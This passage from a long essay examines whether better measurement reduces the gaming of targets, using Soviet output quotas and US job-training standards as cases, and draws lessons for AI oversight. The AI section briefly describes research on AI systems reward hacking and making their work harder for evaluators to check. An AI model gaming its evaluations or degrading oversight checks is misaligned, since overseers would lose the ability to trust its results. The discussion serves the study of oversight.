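# Has better measurement stopped institutions from gaming their targets? Evidence from eight cases and what it implies for AI oversight

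## Proxies, gaming and what better measurement could change

Managers often reward, punish or rank people by a number that stands in for what the institution or the public wants. School systems use test scores to stand in for children's learning, and health services use waiting times to stand in for treating sick people in time. The number is a *proxy*, and what the institution or the public wants is the *goal*, whether or not anyone can measure it. When people improve the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, or that harm it, this is commonly called gaming. A more exact term is *proxy pursuit*.

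In the 1960s, superiors and the public judged some American police departments by their clearance rate, the share of crimes that the police had solved. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1979), in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, recounted the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's finding that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the unsolved burglaries on the books. Each confession raised the clearance rate, and Skolnick believed that many were false. After a false confession, nobody had a reason to keep looking for the real burglar.

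One natural response to gaming is to look for a better measure. Soviet planners changed the units in which they set factory targets. American officials rewrote the standards for job-training centres, and English officials revised the waiting times that hospitals and ambulance services had to meet. Reformers have also reworked school tests, Medicare's payments for sicker patients, the rules around company earnings, European car emissions tests, and the monitoring of air pollution in China and India. Sometimes the gaming fell, and sometimes it moved to something nobody was yet measuring, which is called *displacement*. Judging any of these reforms requires knowing what officials measured before, what they changed, what happened to an outcome recorded independently of the target, and where institutions then directed their effort.

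### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to count the money in an economy, and each country chose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of this. But the British economist Charles Goodhart later wrote in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had chosen as targets, which those events could not easily explain. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he proposed a law to describe the pattern, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on what he called "limited empirical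 observation".

The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (online 2009): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier than Goodhart's and stronger, since he described only a tendency. Neither version implies that performance on the underlying goal gets worse. A proxy can lose its correlation with the goal while performance stays the same or even improves.

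Campbell, who spent much of his career on methods for evaluating social programmes, argued that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's law therefore covers damage to both the indicator and the work it measures. Because the effect grows with use, it also grows with the *stakes*, meaning how much money, status or job security depends on the measure. Campbell based the law on a series of cases, evidence he took seriously but admitted was "predominantly anecdotal".

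The two laws also differ in whether anybody has to misbehave. The economist G. R. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, pointed out that a regularity can be perfectly real and still depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. Change the institutions and it may go, with no cheating at all. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four mechanisms:

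- Selection on an imperfect measure also selects for luck. If a score is the true quality plus random noise, the top scorers are on average less good than their scores, and no choice of measure short of a perfect one avoids this.
- A relationship that holds in the ordinary range may fail at the extremes, where nobody had observed it.
- The regulator's own action may cut the link between measure and goal. Pupils who sit at the front tend to get better grades, but a teacher who moves the weakest pupils to the front will probably not make them better students.
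- Other people, with aims of their own, respond to the measure. Campbell's law belongs here.

Only the last of these is gaming, so a weaker correlation after a number becomes a target is poor evidence, by itself, that anyone gamed the number.

Goodhart added that authorities often want to show they have met the targets they set. They may therefore treat the people they regulate leniently when they notice manipulation, so that they can claim success. This matters for any reform, because the authority responsible for improving a measure may prefer not to improve it.

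In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) proposed one mechanism behind both laws: whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, they create a pressure that tends to weaken the proxy's link to the goal. They also noted that the failure is often only partial. Better measurement may be one way to resist the pressure on a proxy.

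### Two kinds of gaming and four kinds of better measure

*Manipulation* is changing the recorded number without changing the thing it is meant to record. *Diversion* is moving real effort from unmeasured work to measured work, which by itself leaves every recorded number true. Both happen in schools. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a case of manipulation in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. The paper focuses more on diversion, because critics of test-based pay feared that honest teachers might drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

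Some conduct both diverts effort and inflates scores. Coaching pupils in the tricks of one exam, for example, takes up teaching time and raises their scores while teaching them little. The distinction is still worth keeping, because an auditor can catch a falsified record, but there is no false record to find when a teacher has merely stopped teaching music.

"Better" also covers several different things. A measure can improve in four ways:

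- It can be more accurate, so that luck and circumstance move it less. Adjusting a school's results for influences on learning that teachers do not control is an improvement of this kind.
- It can cover more of the goal. As Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, observed, if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's measured results, then science, art and physical education count for nothing. He thought even a crude measure of a neglected subject could be worth a good deal, since schools have usually exhausted the easy gains in what they already measure.
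- It can lie closer to the final outcome. A pupil can raise a school grade by choosing easier classes, which does nothing for later success at college. A record of how the pupil does at college is harder to improve that way, though it arrives years later.
- It can be harder for the measured party to alter, because an outsider takes the reading, or because nobody knows in advance what the assessors will count or how much weight they will give it.

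These improvements trade off against one another. Manheim lists secret and randomised measures among his remedies, but he conceded that secrecy undermines trust and any sense of fairness. Outcomes close to the goal tend to come late and to depend on many things besides the work being judged.

A better measure can also become harmful once people are judged by it. One of Campbell's examples is the body count in Vietnam. Early estimates of enemy casualties were unverifiable and unbelievably large, so the American military introduced a more conservative figure that counted only bodies left on the battlefield. This was more accurate and easier to check. Commanders then began to judge battalions by it, and units began to aim at having bodies to count. Campbell connected this to the massacre of villagers at My Lai. He was interpreting events there and gave no data that would isolate the effect of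 the count, but the case is a useful warning because the measure improved and its use changed at nearly the same time.

### A model of effort under a measured target

Holmstrom and Milgrom gave diversion its standard mathematical treatment. In their model, a principal pays an agent who works on several tasks, and the principal can measure some tasks better than others. Paying for one task makes the agent work harder but also draws the agent's attention away from the other tasks. A small numerical version of the model, with manipulation added and random noise left out, can show what different improvements do.

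The agent chooses measured work $m$, unmeasured work $u$ and manipulation $g$. The record cannot distinguish real measured work from manipulation, so the score is $m+g$. The agent picks the three amounts that maximise

$$b(m+g) + 4(m+u) - \tfrac{1}{2}(m^2+u^2+mu) - \tfrac{1}{2}kg^2 .$$

The first term is the reward, where $b$, the stakes, is how much one more point of score is worth to the agent. The second term covers every reason to work other than the score, such as professional pride. Holmstrom and Milgrom insisted on a term like this because people make some effort without incentive pay, and a badly aimed incentive can destroy that effort. The third term is the strain of working. Its $mu$ part makes the two tasks substitutes, so doing more of one makes an extra hour of the other harder. In the last term, $k$ is the difficulty of manipulation, which audits and penalties raise. The goal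 is worth $m+3u$, so a unit of unmeasured work is worth three times as much as a unit of measured work, and manipulation is worth nothing.

At the agent's best choice, a little more of any activity brings no further gain. Setting the three derivatives to zero gives

$$b + 4 = m + \tfrac{1}{2}u, \qquad 4 = u + \tfrac{1}{2}m, \qquad b = kg .$$

The middle equation rearranges to $u = 4 - \tfrac{1}{2}m$, so every extra unit of measured work costs half a unit of unmeasured work. Putting that into the equation on the left yields

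$$m = \frac{8+4b}{3}, \qquad u = \frac{8-2b}{3}, \qquad g = \frac{b}{k}, \qquad m+3u = \frac{32-2b}{3}.$$

The table gives the results for five settings. In the last row, the agent also earns $b$ for each unit of $u$ and can manipulate only the record of $m$.

| Setting | $m$ | $u$ | $g$ | Score $m+g$ | Goal $m+3u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stakes ($b=0$, $k=2$) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 | 10.7 |
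| Moderate stakes ($b=2$, $k=2$) | 5.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| High stakes ($b=4$, $k=2$) | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Moderate stakes, strict audit ($b=2$, $k=10$) | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| Moderate stakes, $u$ rewarded too ($b=2$, $k=2$) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |

As the stakes go from 0 to 4 the score nearly quadruples and the goal falls by a quarter. The reason is simple arithmetic. One more unit of $m$ adds 1 to the goal and removes half a unit of $u$, which was worth 1.5. Had unmeasured work been worth less than 2 a unit, the same incentive would have helped. Proxy pursuit does not have to leave the public worse off, and whether it does in a given school or hospital depends on quantities that somebody has to go and estimate. (The formulas hold up to $b=4$. Beyond that point $u$ is stuck at zero, and the goal creeps up again because there is nothing left to neglect.)

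Holmstrom and Milgrom reached the same condition in general form. When one task is measured perfectly and the other not at all, the best reward rate is the value of the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured task times the rate at which the measured task crowds it out. Here that is $1 - 3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the principal would ideally charge the agent for a higher score. If the agent can freely lower the score, a negative rate is useless and the best available rate is zero.

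The improvements have very unequal effects. A stricter audit, which raises $k$ from 2 to 10, cuts manipulation from 1 to 0.2 but leaves the neglect of $u$ unchanged, because $k$ does not appear in the equation for $u$. The score becomes more accurate, which helps anyone who relies on it, but the goal is no closer to being met. Even this result is optimistic, because the model treats faking as separate from working. If the two compete for the same hours, an agent who can no longer fake results has more reason to produce real results on what is measured, and $u$ shrinks further.

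More checks can greatly reduce manipulation. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI assistants, proves that if a false claim benefits an agent only when it goes undetected, and each of $K$ independent checks catches it with probability $s$, then the rate of gaming is at most $(1-s)^K$. With three checks that each catch half of all false claims, that is at most one in eight. The result holds only if the checks are truly independent, and it covers only false claims, not a worker quietly neglecting the unmeasured half of the job.

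More accurate measurement can have the side effect of justifying higher rewards. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's benchmark case, in which the tasks do not affect one another, the best reward rate for a task is $B/(1+rC\sigma^2)$, where $B$ is the task's value, $r$ the worker's dislike of risk, $C$ how steeply the strain of effort rises, and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the measure. An institution that followed this rule but ignored $u$ would raise the stakes every time its statisticians improved the data. In the example, each extra unit of $b$ reduces the goal by two thirds of a unit.

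Broader coverage raises the goal far more. When the agent earns the same rate for $u$ as for $m$, the first two equations become $6 = m + \tfrac{1}{2}u$ and $6 = u + \tfrac{1}{2}m$, so both kinds of work settle at 4 and the goal rises from 9.3 to 16. Manipulation does not change. The old score falls from 6.3 to 5, so anyone still watching only that score would conclude that the reform had failed.

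The improvement to 16 depends on $m$ and $u$ being the only valuable tasks. Suppose the job includes a third valuable task, $v$, that nobody measures, with the same pride in the work and the same strain between each pair of tasks. With no stakes, the agent does 2 units of each. Rewarding $m$ alone at $b=2$ gives $m=5$ and $u=v=1$. Rewarding both $m$ and $u$ gives $m=u=4$ and $v=0$, so the agent stops doing the task that is still unmeasured.

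Whether that is a good trade depends on the value of $v$, say $w$ per unit. The goal is then worth $8+2w$ with no rewards attached, $8+w$ under the narrow measure and 16 under the broader one. If $w$ is 3, these are 14, 11 and 16, and the reform is a success despite the displacement. If $w$ is 5, they are 18, 13 and 16. The broader measure is still better than the narrow one, but the institution would have done better never to attach rewards to either. An evaluator who compares only the two measures will miss this.

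Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be best even when good measures of some tasks exist. In one of their examples, a building contractor's unmeasured care is essential to the value of the job, and the best linear contract has no bonus for finishing on time. They also suggested splitting jobs, so that one worker does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. Firms seem to behave somewhat as this theory predicts. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically got no explicit bonus on sales or profit, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. Franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, so they have a reason to look after it. This is evidence about how firms write contracts and only indirectly about gaming.

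### Telling a real gain from a gamed one

A rising score is compatible with everything in the table. To find out what has happened, a study needs an *independent check*, meaning a record of the same outcome to which nobody attaches a reward. Campbell illustrated why the absence of reward matters by comparing Chicago's vote counts with its census. People trusted the census and suspected the vote counts, even though the precautions around vote counting were much more elaborate. He thought this was because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while until recently almost nobody had used the census for political decisions. The police clearance rate had no independent check. Officers could leave a citizen's complaint unrecorded, and there was no separate list of complaints to compare with theirs.

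In a school experiment in Texarkana around 1970, private contractors earned fees based on pupils' gains on an achievement test. They taught pupils the answers to specific questions on the final test, and no one noticed until an outside evaluator did. The obvious check in such a case is to give pupils a different test of the same subjects that doesn't affect the contractors' fees.

But a check has to cover the neglected work as well as the measured task, or else measure an outcome far enough downstream to reflect both. In the model at moderate stakes, the score rises by 3.7, and an honest test of $m$ would confirm 2.7 of that. An evaluator could correctly report that nearly three quarters of the gain was real, even though the goal had fallen from 10.7 to 9.3.

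A test can be statistically valid and still encourage gaming. The economist Derek Neal, writing in Education Next on Holmström's Nobel prize, imagined a testing programme that leads every school to spend three weeks each spring on test practice that builds few lasting skills. Because all the schools do this, differences in their scores still track differences in true achievement. The test therefore passes any check of its correlation with learning, even though every school has lost three weeks of teaching time.

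Neal's example also shows why a study needs a comparison group from outside the scheme. Comparing one tested school with another cannot reveal a harm that testing has done to both. Comparing results before and after the scheme can also mislead, because outcomes change for other reasons. If survival improves by six points in hospitals under a target and by five in similar hospitals without one, the target accounts for about one point of the improvement.

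The way a programme selects participants can also distort its measured results. Campbell noted rumours that some education programmes admitted only the pupils with the lowest scores on a first test. Very low scores are partly bad luck, so these pupils tend to do better the next time even without any teaching. Random assignment removes this problem. Where officials will not allow it, Campbell recommended admitting people strictly by a cut-off score, so that researchers can compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it.

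Finally, an evaluation has to run long enough for people to discover the new measure's weaknesses. An early evaluation will tend to detect the fall in the old gaming and miss the new gaming that replaces it. Manheim advised scheduled reviews for this reason, since even well-designed metrics tend to go wrong as behaviour adapts. His example was a sales target that works at first but then encourages pushiness, which later results in fewer repeat customers. Long follow-up also carries a risk, because a good independent check attracts attention, and once officials begin to reward good results on it, it stops being independent. John and colleagues call the resulting cycle of repair and renewed gaming the proxy treadmill.

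Campbell shared the common hope that using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem, but he noted that V. F. Ridgway had doubted this as early as 1956. The model is consistent with both views. Adding an indicator for $u$ helps enormously if $u$ is the only thing still unmeasured, but reduces $v$ if it is not.

### Why the question matters for AI

Machine learning searches for whatever raises a measurable objective, so people who hand decisions to AI systems will be relying on proxies. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a slow catastrophe in which companies, police forces and legislatures use such systems to pursue profit, low complaint figures and the appearance of solved problems, until those proxies no longer match what people want. He expected people to notice the problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions, which would work "for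 a while", until the system grew too complex for human reasoning to repair. Research on scalable oversight, which seeks methods to help people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided, is partly an attempt to extend that period. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) frames the disagreement in terms of the two laws. If an AI system merely shifts effort toward whatever its evaluators check, better evaluation improves the outcome. If the system can also make its work harder to evaluate, it may degrade the checks faster than people can improve them. The paper offers this as a conjecture, without proof. Human institutions have long faced both kinds of gaming, and have decades of experience repairing measures and seeing how long the repairs last.

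## Soviet planners and their changing output targets

From the end of the 1920s the Soviet state ran most of its economy on output targets. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) explains that an industrial quota was usually a sum in roubles at fixed plan prices, while quotas for food and timber were set by weight or volume. The goal was to supply goods that households and other factories could use, and the proxy was reported output as a share of the plan.

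Joseph Berliner's 1957 study of Soviet managers found that a factory director who fell one percentage point short of the monthly plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200%. The rest of the management team shared in the bonus, so they had reason to help the director meet the plan.

### What each kind of target rewarded

In *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*, Nove (1958) called the measures planners used to judge a factory "success indicators". An invented example shows why the choice of indicator mattered. A clothing factory has 100 hours of labour, pays 3 roubles an hour and can make any of three coats. A child's coat takes 2 hours and 10 roubles of materials, and has an official price of 18 roubles. A heavy coat takes 5 hours and 70 roubles of materials, and has an official price of 90 roubles. An embroidered coat takes 5 hours and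 25 roubles of materials, and has an official price of 55 roubles. The table shows what the factory can report if it makes only one kind of coat.

| Coat | Number | Weight (kg) | Gross value | Profit | Value minus materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's | 50 | 40 | 900 | 100 | 400 |
| Heavy | 20 | 80 | 1,800 | 100 | 400 |
| Embroidered | 20 | 30 | 1,100 | 300 | 600 |

A target set in number of items favours children's coats, while one set in weight favours heavy coats. A target in gross roubles also favours heavy coats, because gross value includes the cloth. The factory reports 1,800 roubles for heavy coats, of which 1,400 is material that somebody else made. The last two columns favour embroidery. None of the columns measures which coats people need.

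In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained publicly that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could because planners measured their output in tonnes. Counting items instead rewarded quantity over reliability. Time's *Pitfalls In the Planning* described a system that valued 100 trucks prone to breakdown above ten that ran smoothly.

The best-known example is a nail factory. In the usual version, retold by a Skeptics Stack Exchange user who asked whether it was true, the factory made hundreds of thousands of tiny, useless nails when Moscow set its quota by number, and huge spikes when Moscow changed the quota to weight. Replies to the question pointed to a Soviet cartoon of a single gigantic nail. In the caption, a worker asks who needs it, and a factory official answers that this is irrelevant because they have fulfilled the plan. Nobody has tied the giant nail to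 a real factory or date. The cartoon exaggerates a real problem for satire, so it should not count as evidence of how large the problem was.

### The ratchet effect

Planners used a factory's latest output as a guide when setting next year's target, so a good year led to a harder target. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and Martin Weitzman modeled it formally in 1980.

Suppose a factory earns a bonus of one rouble for each unit above its target. Each year planners move the target by half the gap between it and actual output. A factory that makes one extra unit this year, then returns to its old level, faces a target that is 0.5 units higher next year, 0.25 higher the year after, then 0.125, and so on. These add up to one full unit, so the factory eventually loses the whole rouble it gained. A manager who cares less about later years still comes out slightly ahead. If planners close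 a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap each year and the manager discounts the future at rate $r$, the part of the bonus that is really worth having is

$$\frac{r}{r+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $r = 0.1$, this is one sixth. Real Soviet managers had even more reason for caution, because a higher target also made them more likely to miss the threshold and lose the entire bonus.

Harrison's archival evidence fits this account. In 16 cases, managers lied about fulfilling the plan and the records give the figure they reported. The lowest figure was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%. These managers could have reported higher figures, and there were generous rewards for exceeding the plan, yet they stopped almost exactly at the target. The ratchet would explain this, although a bigger lie was presumably also riskier.

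Managers also hid capacity so that they could meet a sudden increase in the quota. A textile factory near Vladimir fulfilled its 1952 plan with equipment that the plan did not allow for, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan left land off its books in 1958, which made its yields look better. Changing the unit of the target doesn't solve this problem, because a manager who reveals spare capacity will get a higher target whether planners count tonnes or roubles. More accurate information about the factory lets planners set targets closer to what it can produce, which gives the manager a stronger reason to hide capacity.

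### The reforms of 1965 and 1979

In 1965 the government, under the premier Alexei Kosygin, demoted gross output and began to judge enterprises mainly on sales and profit. Gross output had rewarded factories for making goods that nobody would take and for wasting materials. Counting only what a factory sold was meant to end the first problem, and counting profit the second. In *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, the economist Fedorenko (1967) expected the change to make production more efficient, though most enterprises were then still working under the old rules.

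Growth picked up at first, but the gains soon faded and the government reversed much of the reform. One weakness was that a sales target only disciplines a producer whose customers can refuse to buy. Soviet buyers faced chronic shortages and usually had an assigned supplier, so they took what they could get. Sales, like gross output, also included the cost of materials. Profit did not, but it depended on prices that officials set. If the price office in the coat example lowers the price of the embroidered coat from 55 roubles to 40, the factory's profit from making it falls from 300 roubles to nothing. The factory then makes more profit from either of the other coats, even though neither the embroidered coat nor the demand for it has changed.

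Planners also set targets for quality and for assortment, meaning the mix of products, to stop factories from making shoddy goods or dropping awkward items to reach a total. In the multitask model, widening coverage this way can do a great deal of good, but each target covered only part of the problem. If a product list specifies only shoes and boots, the factory can still choose the easiest sizes. A target for the share of goods in the top quality grade gives the factory a reason to seek a better grade for the same goods. A factory that could not meet all its targets had to choose which to miss, and it would tend to favor the ones that carried the bonus.

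The 1979 reform returned to the problem of materials with a new main indicator, *normative net output*, which credited a factory with a fixed allowance for wages and profit on each product and left out materials. This corresponds to the last column of the table, provided the allowances are right. A factory could no longer raise its score by using more expensive cloth, but it could still do so by favouring products with generous allowances, often those that officially needed a lot of labour. Officials now had to set an allowance as well as a price for every product.

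By 1984 the government was testing new rules in five industrial ministries. Hewett (1984), in *Soviet Central Planning*, saw these experiments as preparation for another reform package and noted that reforms now came every five or six years, roughly in step with the five-year plans. Berliner called this the "routinization" of reform. Gertrude Schroeder, an American specialist on the Soviet economy, had described it in 1979 as a "treadmill of reforms". Hewett thought the phrase apt but incomplete because Western analysts were on the treadmill too.

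It is hard to establish how much any single reform changed the gaming, because the reforms covered most of the economy and left no comparable group of Soviet factories outside them for long. The CIA and the Soviet economist Grigorii Khanin both estimated slower growth in national income than the official figures showed, which suggests that the official figures exaggerated growth. But these estimates cover the whole economy and partly rely on output figures that enterprises themselves reported, so they can't show whether the change to profit or to net output led factories to make more useful goods. The evidence for displacement comes mostly from the incentives and from the behaviour of the planners, who kept finding new faults to correct.

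### Fraud in the archives

In the plainest form of manipulation, managers reported fictional goods, known in Russian as *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Until the archives opened, researchers relied on the Soviet press and on emigrants, who mostly said that small deceptions were everywhere and large ones were rare because they were dangerous.

Harrison assembled two sets of records from 1943 to 1962. One comes from a crackdown that followed a secret decree of July 1946. It led to 160 trials, and the justice ministries summarised 59 for Moscow. The other consists of 101 investigations by the party's control commission, which upheld the complaint in 88. Where the records allow a calculation, the average fraud was 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party cases. The average loss to the state was about 125,000 roubles in the trials and 1.7 million in the party cases, when a public employee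 earned between 570 and 1,000 roubles a month.

Some of the frauds involved reporting output before it was produced. Tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk reported on 31 August 1943 that it had completed that month's plan, but it did not complete it until 15 September. At the end of September it was 44% short of that month's plan and again reported success. The regional party secretary knew, and told the director to catch up quietly. The scheme probably came to light because the factory won third prize in a national competition and the workers, who knew they had not earned it, began to complain.

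Other frauds required the buyer's cooperation. In Ovruch, in Ukraine, farms "sold" 2,000 tons of potatoes to the state in November 1960 at 340 roubles a ton, and got receipts showing that the farms were storing the potatoes until spring. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms paid the procurement office 700 roubles a ton for potatoes it had never received. Both sides had fulfilled their plans, but the farms had lost 720,000 roubles and the industrial towns that should have received the potatoes got none.

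The largest scandal began with Khrushchev's campaign to match American meat consumption by 1965. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, promised enormous increases in meat production. Riazan slaughtered breeding stock and horses, and officials counted the same meat repeatedly as it passed between provinces. Shops and farm finances provided something close to an independent check on the reported output. Meat did not appear in the shops, and by October 1960 Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and debts of 350.2 million. The scandal became public in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself.

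Harrison inferred that at least a hundred petty frauds were committed for every one in the files. The inference is based on a review of scientific misconduct, in which 2% of scientists admitted fabricating data and 34% admitted lesser faults, or seventeen minor offenders for each major one. Nearly all the cases in the Soviet files were major, so most of the minor ones must be missing. In Harrison's illustrative calculation, one major fraud in three came to light but only about one minor fraud in a thousand.

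This is a rough guess, since factory directors may not cheat in the same proportions as scientists. The same assumptions applied to the 88 party cases give roughly 4,000 petty frauds in twenty years. That is not many for a country where tens of thousands of enterprises reported every month, so the belief that nearly everyone did it still rests on the interviews.

The archives offer stronger evidence on why fraud persisted. Four in five party cases ended in reassignment or something milder, and investigators considered prosecution in only one in seven. Regional officials needed the same good figures as the managers below them (Chinese officials later faced a similar conflict over pollution targets). Harsh campaigns worked only briefly. In June 1947 Russia's justice minister reported that none of the new cases involved offences committed since the decree, but fraud surged again around 1952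 and rose even more in 1960. The files stop in 1962, so they can't show whether later reforms reduced fraud. A Soviet statistical official interviewed in 1989 thought they hadn't, and said that pripiski were "a system" that had survived decades of monitoring.

### Were missing prices and customers the real problem?

Many economists would say that no indicator would have worked, because factories lacked customers who could buy elsewhere and prices that rose when goods were scarce. *Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies*, a Western review of why new technology spread slowly under central planning, found that successive reforms had not changed the results significantly. It blamed economic institutions, including prices set by officials and rewards tied to the plan.

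The fraud cases support a good part of this. Industrial buyers could tell at once when a delivery was short or defective, so the information already existed. They often kept quiet because they depended on the supplier's goodwill and had their own plans to fulfil. In Cheliabinsk, officials accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished at the end of 1960, though the buildings lacked things such as plastering, heating and water, and some had no roof. Residents protested and the press took up the story, but the provincial party defended those responsible. A more accurate count of apartments would have helped only if someone with power over the builders had wanted to use it.

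Measurement still matters despite this objection. A market price is a measure that buyers correct by refusing to buy, and the 1965 reformers tried to imitate it without giving buyers that power. False accounts also occur among firms that have customers and free prices. In a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey that Harrison cites, 6.6% of firms that didn't tie senior executives' pay to performance had experienced accounting fraud in the past year, compared with 15.5% of firms where performance determined more than half of executive pay. The firms differed in other ways too, so pay may not explain the whole gap.

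## American job-training centres and their repeatedly revised standards

The Soviet reforms had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much each one achieved. The evidence on an American job-training programme is firmer, because researchers ran a randomised experiment on it while the government was rewarding local offices for their scores.

Congress created the programme with the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. More than 620 local centres offered poor adults and young people classroom courses, subsidised training with employers and help finding work. The law defined the goal unusually clearly, as how much taking part increased people's employment and earnings and reduced their dependence on welfare. Centres had money for less than 3% of the people who qualified, so staff had much choice over whom to admit.

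The government set aside 6% of the budget, mainly for awards to centres that met their standards. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) reported that a successful centre could add as much as 20 to 30% to its regular budget. Staff could not take the money as bonuses, but centres valued it because they could spend it more freely than their other funds.

*Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004) lists four original measures for adults: the share of trainees in work when they left the programme, the same share among welfare recipients, the average wage of those who found jobs, and the cost per job placement. The Department of Labor also offered states a statistical model that lowered a centre's target if local unemployment was high or its trainees faced greater obstacles to work.

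All four measures recorded trainees' outcomes without comparing them with what would have happened without the programme. Suppose one trainee would have earned $9,000 without help and earns $9,500 with it, while another would have earned $2,000 and earns $5,000. The first looks better on these measures, although the second gained six times as much. Officials knew about this problem, but measuring gains properly is slow and expensive. The experiment covered only 16 centres, took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million.

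### Choosing the day to count a trainee

Training had no fixed end, and under the previous programme centres decided for themselves when a trainee had left. The Department of Labor found that some kept people enrolled for two or three years after last seeing them. Unemployed trainees counted as failures only once they had officially left, so the 1982 programme required centres to close a case after the trainee had gone 90 days without training services.

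Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, described how centres used those 90 days. If a trainee had a job on the last day of training, staff typically closed the case at once, before the trainee could lose the job. Otherwise, they waited until the trainee found work, or until the ninetieth day if that never happened. Using records from the 16 centres in the experiment, Courty and Marschke estimated that choosing the date this way raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%, a gain equal to nearly a fifth of the reported rate, according to the 2011 book *The Performance of Performance Standards* by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues.

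The way centres timed case closures at the end of the year is harder to defend than waiting for a trainee to find work, which could also be good casework. Suppose the standard is 64%, and on the last day of the year a centre has closed 100 cases, 66 of them with the trainee in work. It also has ten unemployed people who have finished training but still have some of their 90 days left. The centre can close three of these cases and still pass, since 66 out of 103 is 64.1%, so it carries the other seven into the next year. If 75 trainees were in work, it could close all ten and still pass. If only 60 were, it would fail even without closing any of the ten, so it would benefit from closing them all now and starting the new year without them.

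Job-training centres closed the cases of unemployed trainees sooner when the centres' performance was far above or far below the standard than when it was near the standard. No plausible theory of what helps trainees would predict this pattern.

*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that moving dates to improve scores damaged the programme's real goal. Training raised earnings less at the centres that did the most strategic timing. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who trained in June gained less from it. Courty and Marschke concluded that managing the dates took staff time away from training. If staff had only been moving dates, the harm would have been small, because the government could have marked down everybody's score.

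Bad management could explain the differences between centres, since a badly run centre might both game more and teach worse. The June results are harder to explain by bad management, although people who train in June may differ from other trainees. Together the results are good evidence that the gaming did harm, but they don't show how large the harm was in dollars.

### The 1990 revision

In 1988 the Department of Labor added measures taken 13 weeks after a trainee left. In 1990 it dropped the measures taken on the leaving date, partly because congressional investigators had found that centres favoured quick job placement over lasting skills. The new measures included weeks worked and earnings over the whole 13 weeks. A centre could still choose when that period began, but it gained less from the choice, because a trainee employed on the chosen day might lose the job a week later.

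In early 1994 Courty and Marschke asked managers at the 16 centres what they had done next. Of the 11 who answered the relevant question, nine said staff now kept in touch with trainees or their employers during the 13 weeks. One centre rang trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13 and arranged counselling for anyone out of work. Another offered childcare, transport and clothing allowances, and some centres pressed employers to keep trainees on. The managers said all this stopped after the third month.

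Some of the help was probably useful, since a parent with childcare is more likely to keep a job. But a centre concerned with a trainee's long-term prospects would have had no reason to stop helping at week 13. Courty and Marschke suspected that the reform had only shifted the centres' attention to a date three months later. The survey is small and relies on managers' memories, so it is better evidence that centres used the new tactics than of how much those tactics raised scores.

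Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, tried to detect gaming statistically. They compared how closely a measure tracked the programme's true goal before and after the government began to reward performance on it. A fall in the correlation would suggest gaming, and the data on the follow-up measures were consistent with such a fall. A correlation can weaken for reasons other than gaming, but managers had described tactics that would weaken this one. Officials also cannot choose a safe measure just by checking how well it predicts the goal before it is rewarded, because nobody has tried to game it yet.

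The government also dropped the cost measure in 1990 because it believed the measure discouraged longer training. With a fixed budget, a centre could lower its cost per placement only by placing more people, which had reinforced the push for quick jobs. Providers of expensive classroom courses had also lobbied to remove the measure.

Marschke's 2002 study, which Heckman and colleagues summarise in their book, found that the follow-up measures seemed to encourage training that raised long-term earnings. But officials had removed the cost measure at the same time, and this had the opposite effect. Centres offered more classroom vocational training, which was the most expensive of the main services and raised earnings the least.

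Courty and Marschke suggested checking on each trainee at a random date within a long window. Staff then could not concentrate their help on one known week, and would do best by keeping trainees in work throughout the window. Feedback would be slower, however, because the results would be incomplete until the window closed.

### Testing the measures against the experiment

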